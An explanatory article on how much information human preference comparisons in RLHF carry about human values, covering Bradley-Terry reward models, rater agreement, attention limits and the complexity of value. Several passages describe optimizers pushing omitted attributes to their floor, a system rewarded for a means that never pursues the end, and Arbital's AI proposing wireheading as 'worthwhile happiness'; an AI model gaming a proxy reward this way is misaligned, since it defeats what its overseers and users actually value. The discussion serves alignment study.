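# How much human preference comparisons can reveal about human values

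## Learning a reward from comparisons, and the argument about information

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it for tasks such as writing poetry, where nobody can write down a rule for what counts as a good output. The judgment is usually a preference comparison, also called a label or a pairwise comparison, in which a person sees two outputs for the same request and says which is better. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any output a single score, and then adjust the AI system until its outputs score higher.

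Developers use the method to teach tone and clarity, and also honesty, harmlessness and other things called human values. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists the idea that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis of human values among the method's presumptions. One challenge to this presumption is that the answer to "which is better?" contains very little information, while a full account of what people value seems to contain a great deal.

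### From comparisons to a score

Collecting comparisons starts with an interface and a set of instructions. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from his course on RLHF, shows several interfaces. Annotators for Anthropic's early models rated their preference on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favor one answer. Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, let visitors declare a tie. ChatGPT has shown ordinary users two answers side by side. Paid annotators work from pages of guidance on what to reward, which outsiders rarely see. Lambert reports that in practice almost everyone reduces the judgments to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards most of the detail.

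The result is a long list of triples, each containing a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cautions that these labels are not ground truth as answers in a mathematical dataset are, because people make them under time pressure and two reasonable annotators may disagree.

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference between their scores r(A) and r(B):

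$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73 percent chance that a rater picks A. A difference of 3 gives 95 percent, and equal scores give 50 percent. The formula uses only the difference, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73 percent, and a single score means nothing by itself.

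Training starts from the recorded choices and works back to the scores, adjusting the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, and the larger penalty changes the scores more. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that returns one number.

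The Bradley-Terry model is convenient, but it makes a strong assumption. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that the model assumes a single reward determines human preference, and that the standard method also assumes one reward function can represent all annotators. A rater who likes brevity and a rater who likes thoroughness therefore contribute to the same scale. Bradley-Terry is still the dominant choice in open work on reward models, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

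### Optimizing against the score

With a reward model in hand, developers let the AI system generate outputs, score them, and adjust the system toward outputs with higher scores. They add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the exact solution to this trade-off. The tuned model produces an output y for a prompt x with probability

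$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x, y)}$$

where π_base is the starting model and β sets how strongly the reward counts against the penalty.

Suppose the two answers from before, with scores of 2 and 1, are the only possible answers, and the starting model is equally likely to give either. At β = 1, the tuned model gives answer A 73 percent of the time, which is as often as raters chose it. At β = 10, it gives A 99.995 percent of the time. Strong optimization makes the model almost certain to give an answer with a moderately higher score, regardless of why that answer scored higher.

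Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs. DPO still has a reward, implicit in how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and the information about preferences still comes from the same pairs. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) takes DPO as its starting point.

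Strong optimization matters most for whatever the score leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modeled a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes fewer than L of them, under a resource limit that forces trade-offs. They proved that if the machine's optimization settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If an omitted attribute were above its floor, the machine could still improve its score by lowering that attribute and using the freed resources to raise one in its objective. Their example is a recommender system whose designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, while the squares of the four may sum to at most 100. The best balance puts each at 5, for a total of 20. With floors of zero, a system that maximizes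 only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 and reduces the others to zero, for a total of about 14. Reaching a floor is not always disastrous, but a second theorem gives conditions under which true utility falls below any chosen level. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable, and the floor of some omitted attribute must be low enough. These results assume a fixed objective that the machine pursues to the end; the same paper shows that a person who keeps revising the objective can, under further assumptions, end up better off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) demonstrates a danger other than omission by constructing a case in which a score that gives even a small reward to a mere means leads the optimized system to stay at the means and never pursue the end.

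### Bits, entropy and mutual information

The information in comparisons can be measured in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities that can be told apart, so twenty bits can single out one item among 2²⁰, a little over a million.

A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is more predictable, and each toss of it tells an observer less. Entropy is the average information in an outcome. For an event with probability p it is

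$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1 - p) \log_2 (1 - p)$$

This is 1 bit for the fair coin, 0.47 bits for the coin that favors heads, and zero for a coin with two heads. It never exceeds 1 bit when there are only two possible outcomes.

Often a toss matters only for what it reveals about something else. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a drawer holds a fair coin and a two-headed one, and someone takes one at random and tosses it once. Before the toss, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin it is. Tails, which comes up a quarter of the time, shows that the coin is fair. Heads only raises the probability of the two-headed coin to two thirds, leaving 0.92 bits of uncertainty. On average 0.69 bits remain, so the toss provides 0.31 bits of information about the coin, although the entropy of the toss itself is 0.81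 bits.

In RLHF, the rater's choice corresponds to the toss, and the rater's values to the coin in the drawer. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the thing observed, so a choice between two outputs supplies at most one bit about anything, including human values, and N choices supply at most N bits. The information budget is the total information about human values that all the feedback used in training can supply. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) describes selecting which pairs to compare by a proxy for the gain in mutual information, and reports that this beat every other method tried when annotations were scarce.

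### How many comparisons there are

Public collections of comparisons vary in size by a factor of several hundred and differ in who judged them. Crowdworkers labeled HH-RLHF, an early and widely used set of dialogues from Anthropic. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports the number of HH-RLHF pairs left after filtering by length. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) describes, has four judgments on every pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowdworkers. AI generated the feedback in UltraFeedback, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. Larger collections mix human and AI feedback. One with about 700,000 comparisons, which *Skywork-Reward* (2024) used as a baseline, includes both HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback.

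The table gives the most that each collection could carry at one bit per judgment, in kilobytes of 8,000 bits.

| Collection | Judgments | Labels from | Upper limit | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 41,844 (on 10,461 pairs) | people | 5 kB | *ResponseRank* |
| HH-RLHF, training part, filtered | 70,781 | people | 9 kB | *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* |
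| Skywork v0.2 | about 77,000 | people and models | 10 kB | Christian and colleagues |
| Preference 700K | about 700,000 | people and models | 88 kB | *Skywork-Reward* |
| Unified Feedback | about 850,000 | people and models | 106 kB | Christian and colleagues |
| SynPref-40M, curated part | 26 million | mostly models | 3,250 kB | Liu and colleagues |

The dataset in the last row is so large because most of the vetting was automated. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million, which they believed to be the largest curated mixture at the time. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 of these, and language models and reward models vetted the rest. The human-verified total may be only about 80,000 to 120,000, since fewer than twenty annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgments a week for about nine months. These annotators also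 worked from criteria that language models had drafted for each pair, and they could use search engines and chatbots. A model's label can still be informative about human values, but that information originally came from people, through the text the model trained on or the human-labeled examples in its prompt.

Smaller sets are still used. *RightDiff* (2026) drew on the Skywork collection and three other public sources, had a language model annotate every pair, and ended with about 109,000 pairs. The private sets behind commercial systems may be larger than any in the table, but their sizes are hard to know because contracts with data vendors often restrict publication. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of the modern pipeline.

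### The argument

The case against comparisons depends on how the information budget compares with the description length of human values, which is the number of bits needed to specify them to a receiver with stated background knowledge. Its simplest form has four premises.

1. A preference comparison supplies at most one bit.
2. Human values have many independent dimensions.
3. Fixing each dimension costs bits.
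4. The datasets in use, or any that developers could realistically collect, supply fewer bits than the total required.

Many different sets of human values therefore fit the recorded choices equally well, and something other than those choices determines which set the reward model learns.

The simplest kind of reward model illustrates the second and third premises. It scores an output by a weighted sum of attributes such as accuracy, warmth and length. The feature dimension, d, is the number of attributes that have their own weight, so a set of values is a list of d weights, or a point in a space with d dimensions. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course materials, shows that one choice places this point on one side of a plane through the origin. That leaves half of the space open, so locating the point more precisely takes many choices, with planes at different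 angles. Fixing one weight to one of 256 levels takes 8 bits if all levels are equally likely beforehand, so fixing d independent weights takes 8d bits under the same assumption.

Other critics object to the form of comparisons. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) describes a critical roadblock for tasks such as trip planning, where success comes in many degrees but preference data give only the order of the outcomes. This objection is separate from the complaint that comparisons provide too few bits, a problem that more data of the same kind would in principle solve.

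There are two common replies to the argument. First, reward models are "not a blank slate", in the words of Christian and colleagues, because developers build them on language models already trained on a vast quantity of human writing. Second, besides choosing between answers, raters can mark the good and bad passages of an answer or write out what is wrong with it.

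## How much information one comparison carries

How far a comparison falls short of one bit depends on two uncertainties. If V stands for a rater's values and C for the rater's choice, their mutual information is

$$I(V; C) = H(C) - H(C \mid V)$$

Here H(C) is the learner's uncertainty about the choice before seeing it. H(C | V) is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the rater's values completely, because the rater might still make a mistake or answer on a whim. H(C) is at most 1 bit, so a comparison supplies a full bit only if the learner considers both choices equally likely and the rater's values fully determine the answer.

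### The cost of noise

Suppose the learner has no idea which answer will win, and the rater picks the one that better fits their values with probability p. Then H(C) is 1 and H(C | V) is H(p), so the label supplies

$$1 - H(p)$$

bits. A rater who is always right supplies 1 bit, and one who guesses supplies nothing. Between those ends the formula is harsh. At p = 0.73, which is the chance the Bradley-Terry model gives the better answer when the scores differ by 1, a label is worth about 0.16 bits. At p = 0.63 it is worth about 0.05, so it takes at least twenty such labels to match a single clean one. Near p = 0.5 the formula is close to 2.9 × (p − 0.5)², which means that halving a rater's edge over guessing leaves about a quarter of the information.

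### What agreement between raters measures

Values have no answer key, so nobody can measure p directly. Developers can measure how often two raters agree on the same pair, and it is easy to mistake that rate for p. But two raters also agree when both are wrong. If each is right with probability p and they err independently, their rate of agreement a is

$$a = p^2 + (1 - p)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

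Agreement of 73 percent therefore implies that p is about 0.84 and that each label carries about 0.36 bits, more than double the figure from using 0.73 as p.

Agreement rates near 73 percent are typical of early work on RLHF. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing summaries agreed with one another 73 percent of the time, from about 65 percent on the hardest pairs to about 80 percent on the easiest. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6 percent agreement among the labelers who produced its training data and 77.3 percent among a separate group. Agreement can be much lower on more subjective questions. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two raters judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56.0 percent of the time. The table converts these rates, assuming independent errors.

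| What raters compared | Agreement | Implied p | Bits per label | Agreement from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness of arguments | 56.0% | 0.67 | 0.09 | *STATe-of-Thoughts* |
| Summaries, hardest pairs | 65% | 0.77 | 0.23 | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |
| Answers to instructions, training labelers | 72.6% | 0.84 | 0.36 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
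| Answers to instructions, separate group | 77.3% | 0.87 | 0.44 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
| Summaries, easiest pairs | 80% | 0.89 | 0.49 | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |

The summarization data allow a rough check on whether errors are independent. Single labels matched the researchers' choices in 72 percent of cases, and the majority of three labels matched them in 77 percent. If labelers and researchers all err independently, and each is correct with probability p near 0.83, the majority of three should match in 78 percent of cases, close to the observed 77 percent.

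This check cannot detect errors that everyone shares. If labelers and researchers all favor a fluent summary over an accurate one, they agree on the wrong answer, and the formula overstates p. The formula can also be wrong when some pairs are harder than others. Suppose half of all pairs are so easy that every rater is right, and the other half so hard that everyone guesses. Raters then agree 75 percent of the time, from which the formula gives p = 0.85 and 0.40 bits. The true average of p is 0.75, and a label carries 0.5 bits on average if the learner can tell the easy pairs from the hard ones, or 0.19 bits if it cannot.

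Published agreement figures also depend on which judgments were removed first. Many datasets are published with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a kappa of 0.890, using a version that gives large disagreements more weight. They collected three to five judgments of each pair, kept the three closest to one another, and dropped the pair if those three still differed widely. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset of ratings, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after similar selection and extra human review. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, used the individual judgments, including those on disputed pairs, and found 0.389 for preferences in HelpSteer2 and 0.268 in MultiPref. Selection makes the remaining labels cleaner,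 but it removes many of the questions on which people differ.

### When disagreement is not error

All these conversions treat disagreement as error around one correct answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) calls this a common abstraction in RLHF and offers an alternative in which changes in the raters' state shift their labels.

Raters may also disagree because they want different things. Zhang and colleagues found that raters took opposite sides on about 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent of those in HelpSteer2. In the samples of these disputes that they read, more than 75 percent involved things like length, complexity or an ambiguous request, while factual or other errors in an answer played a part in only 14 percent of the MultiPref disputes and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 ones. People also differ on values in the ordinary sense. In *Cultivating Pluralism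 In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers that leaned traditional or secular, or toward security or self-expression. Every country had substantial groups on each side.

This changes how much information a label carries. Suppose 70 percent of raters want short answers, 30 percent want thorough ones, and nobody makes mistakes. Two raters picked at random agree 58 percent of the time, which the noise formula converts to p = 0.7 and 0.12 bits per label. But if each label is linked to the rater who made it, it gives the learner 0.88 bits about what that rater wants. Pooling all raters into one reward model discards most of this information, but keeping it means the learner has to infer many people's values instead of one set.

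Asking the same person twice removes differences between people as a source of disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants rejudged pairs of answers to their own questions after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9 percent when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better. If the two sessions were independent readings of an unchanged preference, p would be 0.8 and a label would carry about 0.28 bits overall, or 0.13 bits for a slight preference. The sample is small, but it suggests that even people with identical values would disagree fairly often.

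In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some answers express no preference. In one dataset of ratings from 0 to 100, an annotator gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, where people rated how harmful various requests were, the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Inattention could also explain the inconsistencies, but Ghafouri and colleagues say they persist among annotators who pass attention checks. Some of the 13 points may also come from the scale, because a careless rating of an extremely harmful request can only be too low. Whatever the cause, adding more raters does not cancel out errors that lean in one direction.

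### Limited attention

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, builds inattention into the model of the choice. The target is the deliberative reward, meaning the evaluation a rater would reach after working through everything relevant. If A's deliberative reward exceeds B's by Δ, the chance that the rater picks A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\eta + \beta\Delta), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

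The attention multiplier β, which is never negative, sets how strongly the difference affects the choice. The default term η covers influences on the choice that are unrelated to merit, such as the order of the answers or a familiar format. Both can vary from pair to pair. If β is 1 and η is 0 for every pair, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Xing motivates the formula with rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the cost of acquiring information, and β is the inverse of that cost. The formula does not follow from the theory in full generality, and Xing presents the formula as a simplified description.

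Under this model, raters may split evenly between two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because one is much worse in a way that raters seldom notice, such as a subtle mistake in a fluent explanation. Bradley-Terry training assigns a small difference in reward in either case. When β and η are both zero, every label is a fair coin toss, with one bit of entropy but no mutual information with the reward. A developer who seeks out evenly split pairs because they look informative could collect only noise.

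For small β, the information a label carries about Δ, in bits, is approximately

$$I(\Delta; C) \approx \frac{\sigma(\eta)\,(1 - \sigma(\eta))\,\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)}{2 \ln 2}$$

where Var(Δ) is the variance of Δ under the learner's prior. Information therefore falls with the square of attention. Suppose Δ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and there is no default. At β = 1 the rater picks the better answer 73 percent of the time, and an exact calculation gives 0.16 bits. At β = 0.5 the figures are 62 percent and 0.044 bits, and at β = 0.1 they are 52.5 percent and 0.0018 bits. A strong default lowers the information further. If raters would pick the first answer 90 percent of the time regardless of merit, the factor σ(η)(1 − σ(η)) drops from 0.25 to 0.09.

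Xing also derives a bound on how many independent labels it takes to establish which of two answers is better. With a difference of 1, no default and at most a 5 percent chance of error, the bound is 4 labels at β = 1 and 325 at β = 0.1, assuming the learner knows β. The recorded choices depend only on the sum η + βΔ, so if the learner does not know β, any set of rewards can fit the choices exactly when paired with suitable defaults. More labels of the same kind, a larger reward model or a prior over rewards cannot remove this ambiguity without a further restriction on attention or defaults.

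Uneven attention can turn correct choices into a wrong ranking. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have deliberative rewards of 2, 1 and 0, with no defaults. Raters attend ten times as closely to the difference between B and C as to that between A and C. The table sets the example's free scale parameter to 0.4.

| Pair | Difference in reward | β | Log odds | Raters who pick the better answer |
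|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

The majority is right in every pair, yet if the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores rank B first, with about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. This happens because the differences between scores have to add up. If A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 2, then A must lead C by 2.4, but the raters' choices put that lead at only 0.4. The fit spreads the mismatch over all three pairs, so B's large win over C raises B's score and A's narrow win over C lowers A's. Collecting more of the same comparisons would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

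### Votes, response times and gaze

Scores can reproduce the choices exactly only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. In the example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. Xing looked for nonzero sums in 57,477 contests between 64 language models on Chatbot Arena. After dropping ties, which were 31 percent of the contests, Xing kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, then took the largest group of models connected by those pairs. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 decisive votes. The cyclic share, the part of the variation in log odds that no scores can reproduce, was 4.2 percent.

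Sampling noise alone creates some cyclic share, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best Bradley-Terry fit. The cyclic share averaged 2.5 percent across these simulations and exceeded 3.5 percent in about one in twenty. Under this model, the chance of a share at least as high as the one in the real votes was 0.8 percent.

The misfit is real but small, with the best scores losing 0.0034 bits per comparison, or roughly 0.0013 after correcting for noise. The evidence weakened (p = 0.06) when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Xing adds that the votes pool many prompts and voters, which can create cycles even when everyone pays full attention, and that the analysis covers only the pairs the platform chose to sample. The result rejects a single score per model as an exact account of these votes. It is only weak evidence of inattention, and it does not establish that any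 model's rank is wrong.

To study attention more closely, Xing used an experiment in which each choice had a right answer. Twenty-five participants made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, each time picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the difference between the bars, on a scale from −3 to 3, and recorded choices, response times and gaze. The same difference affected some people's choices far more than others'. The slope corresponding to β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a factor of six, though Xing notes that it reflects effort and eyesight as well as attention.

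A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The second figure is so low because the experiment was symmetric, so participants were as likely overall to choose the left bar when the difference was small as when it was large. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars tied and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Timing could therefore help separate a close call from a large difference that raters missed, which labels alone cannot do. Gaze resembled a default. An extra second spent looking at one bar went with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a full step of real difference. But people may look longer at a bar because they are already about to choose it.

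Xing cautions that judging angles tests perception, not preference, and that response time depends on task difficulty. If the two answers are long, a learner would also have to separate hesitation from reading time. The data would at least be easy to collect, since annotation platforms typically record how long each decision takes.

### What the learner already knows

The formula 1 − H(p) assumes that the learner starts with no idea which answer will win. If the learner already expects one of them to win, H(C) is lower and the label carries less information, however careful the rater is. For a rater with p = 0.84, a label carries about 0.36 bits at even odds. That falls to 0.14 bits if the learner is already 90 percent sure which answer the rater values more, and to under 0.02 bits if it is 99 percent sure.

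Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove a related result for people who must decide without knowing all the facts. One of their examples is an official deciding whether to quarantine a traveler. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, every official lets the traveler go, whether they care more about public health or freedom of movement. If the traveler has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how the official weighs those two concerns, and enough such decisions reveal the weighting to any desired precision. When the right decision is always obvious, no number of observations can reveal the weighting. Comparisons between a good answer and one that is worse in every respect have the same weakness, because raters with very different values make the same choice.

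Comparisons can also duplicate one another. If a second rater with p = 0.84 judges the same pair, and the two err independently, the new label adds about 0.21 bits to the first rater's 0.36. Each further label adds less, and all of them together cannot supply more than one bit about which answer is better. Labels on different pairs also overlap when the pairs test the same trait. After a thousand choices of concise answers over padded ones, one more adds almost no information. Multiplying the number of labels by the information in a single label therefore gives an upper limit on the information in a dataset. Choosing pairs by expected information gain, as Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos did, reduces the overlap, but it does not make raters notice differences they would otherwise miss.

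The length of the responses does not raise the limit. A response in the data of Wang and colleagues averages about 1,700 characters, so a pair takes up some 27,000 bits of storage, and the choice between them at most one. Write X for the prompt and the two responses. The information that text and choice together give about the rater's values is

$$I(V; X, C) = I(V; X) + I(V; C \mid X)$$

If developers pick the pair without regard to the rater's values, the first term is zero, because the text would be the same whoever the rater was. The text still determines which question the rater answers, so a well-chosen pair can bring the second term closer to one bit. The first term is above zero when raters supply part of the text. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* brought questions from their own chat histories, and what people ask reveals something about them before they compare any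 answers.

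## What it means to say that human values have many dimensions

The argument's second premise, that human values have many independent dimensions, can mean at least four things. A dimension may be a named value on a psychologist's list, an attribute with its own weight in a reward function, or a direction in which people differ from one another. Some people who call values high-dimensional mean only that a full description of them would be very long. These meanings give very different counts, so values can have many dimensions in one sense and few in another.

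### Lists of values in psychology

The number of values on a psychologist's list depends on how the psychologist made it. The 1992 version of Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values has ten, including security, achievement and benevolence. Schwartz derived them from three requirements of human life: biological needs, coordination between people, and the survival of groups. He then asked people in 20 countries to rate how strongly each of 56 specific values, such as wisdom or social power, guided their lives. He mapped the answers, placing values close together if people tended to rate them alike, and the 56 fell into regions around a circle that largely matched his ten. The map has two axes, one between openness to change and conservation and the other between self-enhancement and concern for others. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the same circle into nineteen values. The theory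 therefore supports a count of two if one counts the axes, and ten or nineteen depending on how finely one divides the circle.

Moral foundations theory began in 2004, when Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph looked for recurring themes in existing accounts of morality from anthropology and evolutionary theory. Its best-known version has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Later researchers used questionnaires to test whether people's answers cluster this way, and a 2023 revision split fairness into equality and proportionality, making six. The shortest list has two entries, agency (asserting oneself) and communion (belonging with others), which David Bakan proposed on theoretical grounds in 1966. Psychologists later found similar pairs using factor analysis, which replaces many correlated ratings with a few underlying scores and, by design, discards the variation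 those scores don't capture.

Some designers reject fixed lists of values. In value sensitive design, an approach to building technology, designers treat values as open-ended and ask the people affected in each setting which ones matter there (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

### Weights, and differences in weights

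Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start from a list of values for a particular setting and learn two things about them. One is how well each possible outcome serves each value, and the other is how much weight each person gives the values. Applied to a person i and an output y, their approach gives the reward

$$r_i(y) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_{ij}\, g_j(y)$$

where g_j(y) measures how well y serves value j, and w_ij is the weight that person i gives to that value. Here the designers fix the feature dimension d when they choose the list. A reward model built on a language model has no such list, and its last step usually puts a weight on each of several thousand internal features, such as 4,096 in a typical model with eight billion parameters.

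People may differ in far fewer than d ways. Suppose a reward function has twenty attributes, and people who give more weight to candor always give less to reassurance, in fixed proportion, while everyone agrees about the other eighteen. One number per person then captures every difference between people. In general, if people's weights vary along k directions around an average, person i's weights are

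$$w_i = \bar{w} + a_{i1}u_1 + \dots + a_{ik}u_k$$

where w̄ is the average, each u is a direction, and each a is the person's position along it. Analysts often estimate k with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most.

A value that everyone weights equally adds nothing to k, however important it is. For example, almost everyone would object to a reply that mocked a mourner, so this objection would not appear among the directions in which people differ, even though a reward model still has to learn it.

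### Description length

A complete description of someone's values must include the functions g_j as well as the weights. Ten weights at 8 bits each take only 80 bits, but a weight on benevolence is useless to a receiver that cannot recognize benevolence in a conversation. Kolmogorov complexity formally measures description length as the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

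*Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, roughly estimates how much information it takes to describe human values by counting books. A handful of good parenting books, about 10 megabytes, can noticeably change how people raise children, so the post puts everything parents learn about the task at about 100 megabytes, which is its low estimate. Its high estimate counts a hundred long textbooks on each of a hundred subjects, such as medicine and sociology, which come to as much as a terabyte with illustrations. The 26 million comparisons in SynPref-40M could carry at most 3,250 kilobytes, about one-thirtieth of even the low estimate.

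These figures measure stored text, which is only a loose guide to the length of the shortest description. They also depend on what the receiver already has. The parenting estimate assumes a language model that can predict how people would react to things, because human parents can imagine how a child feels. A commenter on the post adds that a receiver with a snapshot of the internet would need a much shorter description of human values, and that this lower figure is more relevant for AI systems that learn from such data.

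### Two replies to a grieving user

Suppose a woman tells an AI system that her father died last week, that she had not called him for months, and that she fears he thought she no longer cared. A rater has to choose between a reassuring reply, which tells her that he knew she loved him, and a candid one, which admits that nobody can know what he was thinking and asks her what he was like.

Schwartz's list barely captures the conflict, because its benevolence category covers both helpfulness and honesty. A developer might score the replies on six attributes: comfort, truthfulness, length, practical advice, religious language and willingness to listen. Raters might agree about most of these and differ only in how much candor they want and whether they welcome religious consolation. A developer who prefers the candid reply could tell an English speaker, "Comfort her, but do not claim to know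 what her father thought." That sentence has 62 characters, or about 500 bits at 8 bits per character. A receiver that knew nothing about death, guilt or families would need a much longer explanation.

| Sense of "dimension" | What it counts | Count in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological construct | Schwartz values that the choice involves | 1 |
| Feature dimension | Weights in the reward function | 6 with named attributes, or about 4,000 with a language model's internal features |
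| Direction of difference | Ways in which raters' preferences vary | 2 |
| Description length | Bits needed to specify the better choice | About 500 for an English speaker, far more for a receiver without that background |

### The thesis that value is complex and fragile

Much of the belief that human values are too complicated to specify comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morality in detail. He imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, the desire to avoid repetition. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feelings people enjoy, but not their connection to real events, might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third mind might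 make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is not sure that this is possible. He claims that losing any one of several components would ruin the outcome, but not that every component is equally vital. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he picks sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important, though he calls making any such short list a fool's errand.

Yudkowsky considers the human taste for novelty for its own sake an accident of evolution. One objection is that any intelligent mind would develop something like boredom because exploring is useful. He replies that most minds would explore only as much as their goals required and then exploit the best option they had found.

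Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, makes three separate claims: value contains many independent facts that no simple rule generates, no clever principle compresses those facts, and small errors in them destroy most of the value. The entry illustrates the first claim with a developer who asks an AI system for worthwhile happiness. The system proposes tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a brain with a wire in its pleasure center, then a person in a perfect simulation. After each proposal, the developer adds a requirement that the system could not have inferred from the earlier ones.

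Arbital uses a counting argument to support the claim that human values are incompressible. There are 2⁸⁰ times as many strings of 1,000 bytes as of 990 bytes, so almost no 1,000-byte string can be described in 990 bytes. This argument is weaker for human values because they are not a string picked at random. Evolution, upbringing and culture produced them, and things with a common origin often share patterns that make them compressible.

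The third claim is that value is fragile. Arbital suggests that an AI system with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification might achieve none of the possible value instead of 95 percent. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialing nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which does not connect the caller to someone 90 percent similar to a friend. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* doubts the comparison because the digits of a phone number are equally important, whereas in most fields a few facts are vital and the rest are refinements. Even in an airliner, a failure in the seats or the entertainment system rarely causes a crash. The post concedes that most details can be vital in adversarial situations, where an opponent looks for any mistake.

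How fragile value is also depends on how its parts combine. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends the view that the goodness of a thing is the sum of the goodness of its features, though he acknowledges that this view seems unpopular in ethics and economics. Losing one of ten equal features leaves 90 percent of the total if the features add, but nothing if they multiply. Yudkowsky's examples are closer to products, since he sees little worth in endless pleasure without novelty. Strong optimization can cause large losses even in a sum, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example, and Yudkowsky's cases also involve a mind that reshapes the whole future. A chatbot that gives candor slightly too little weight may only give the grieving woman a somewhat worse answer.

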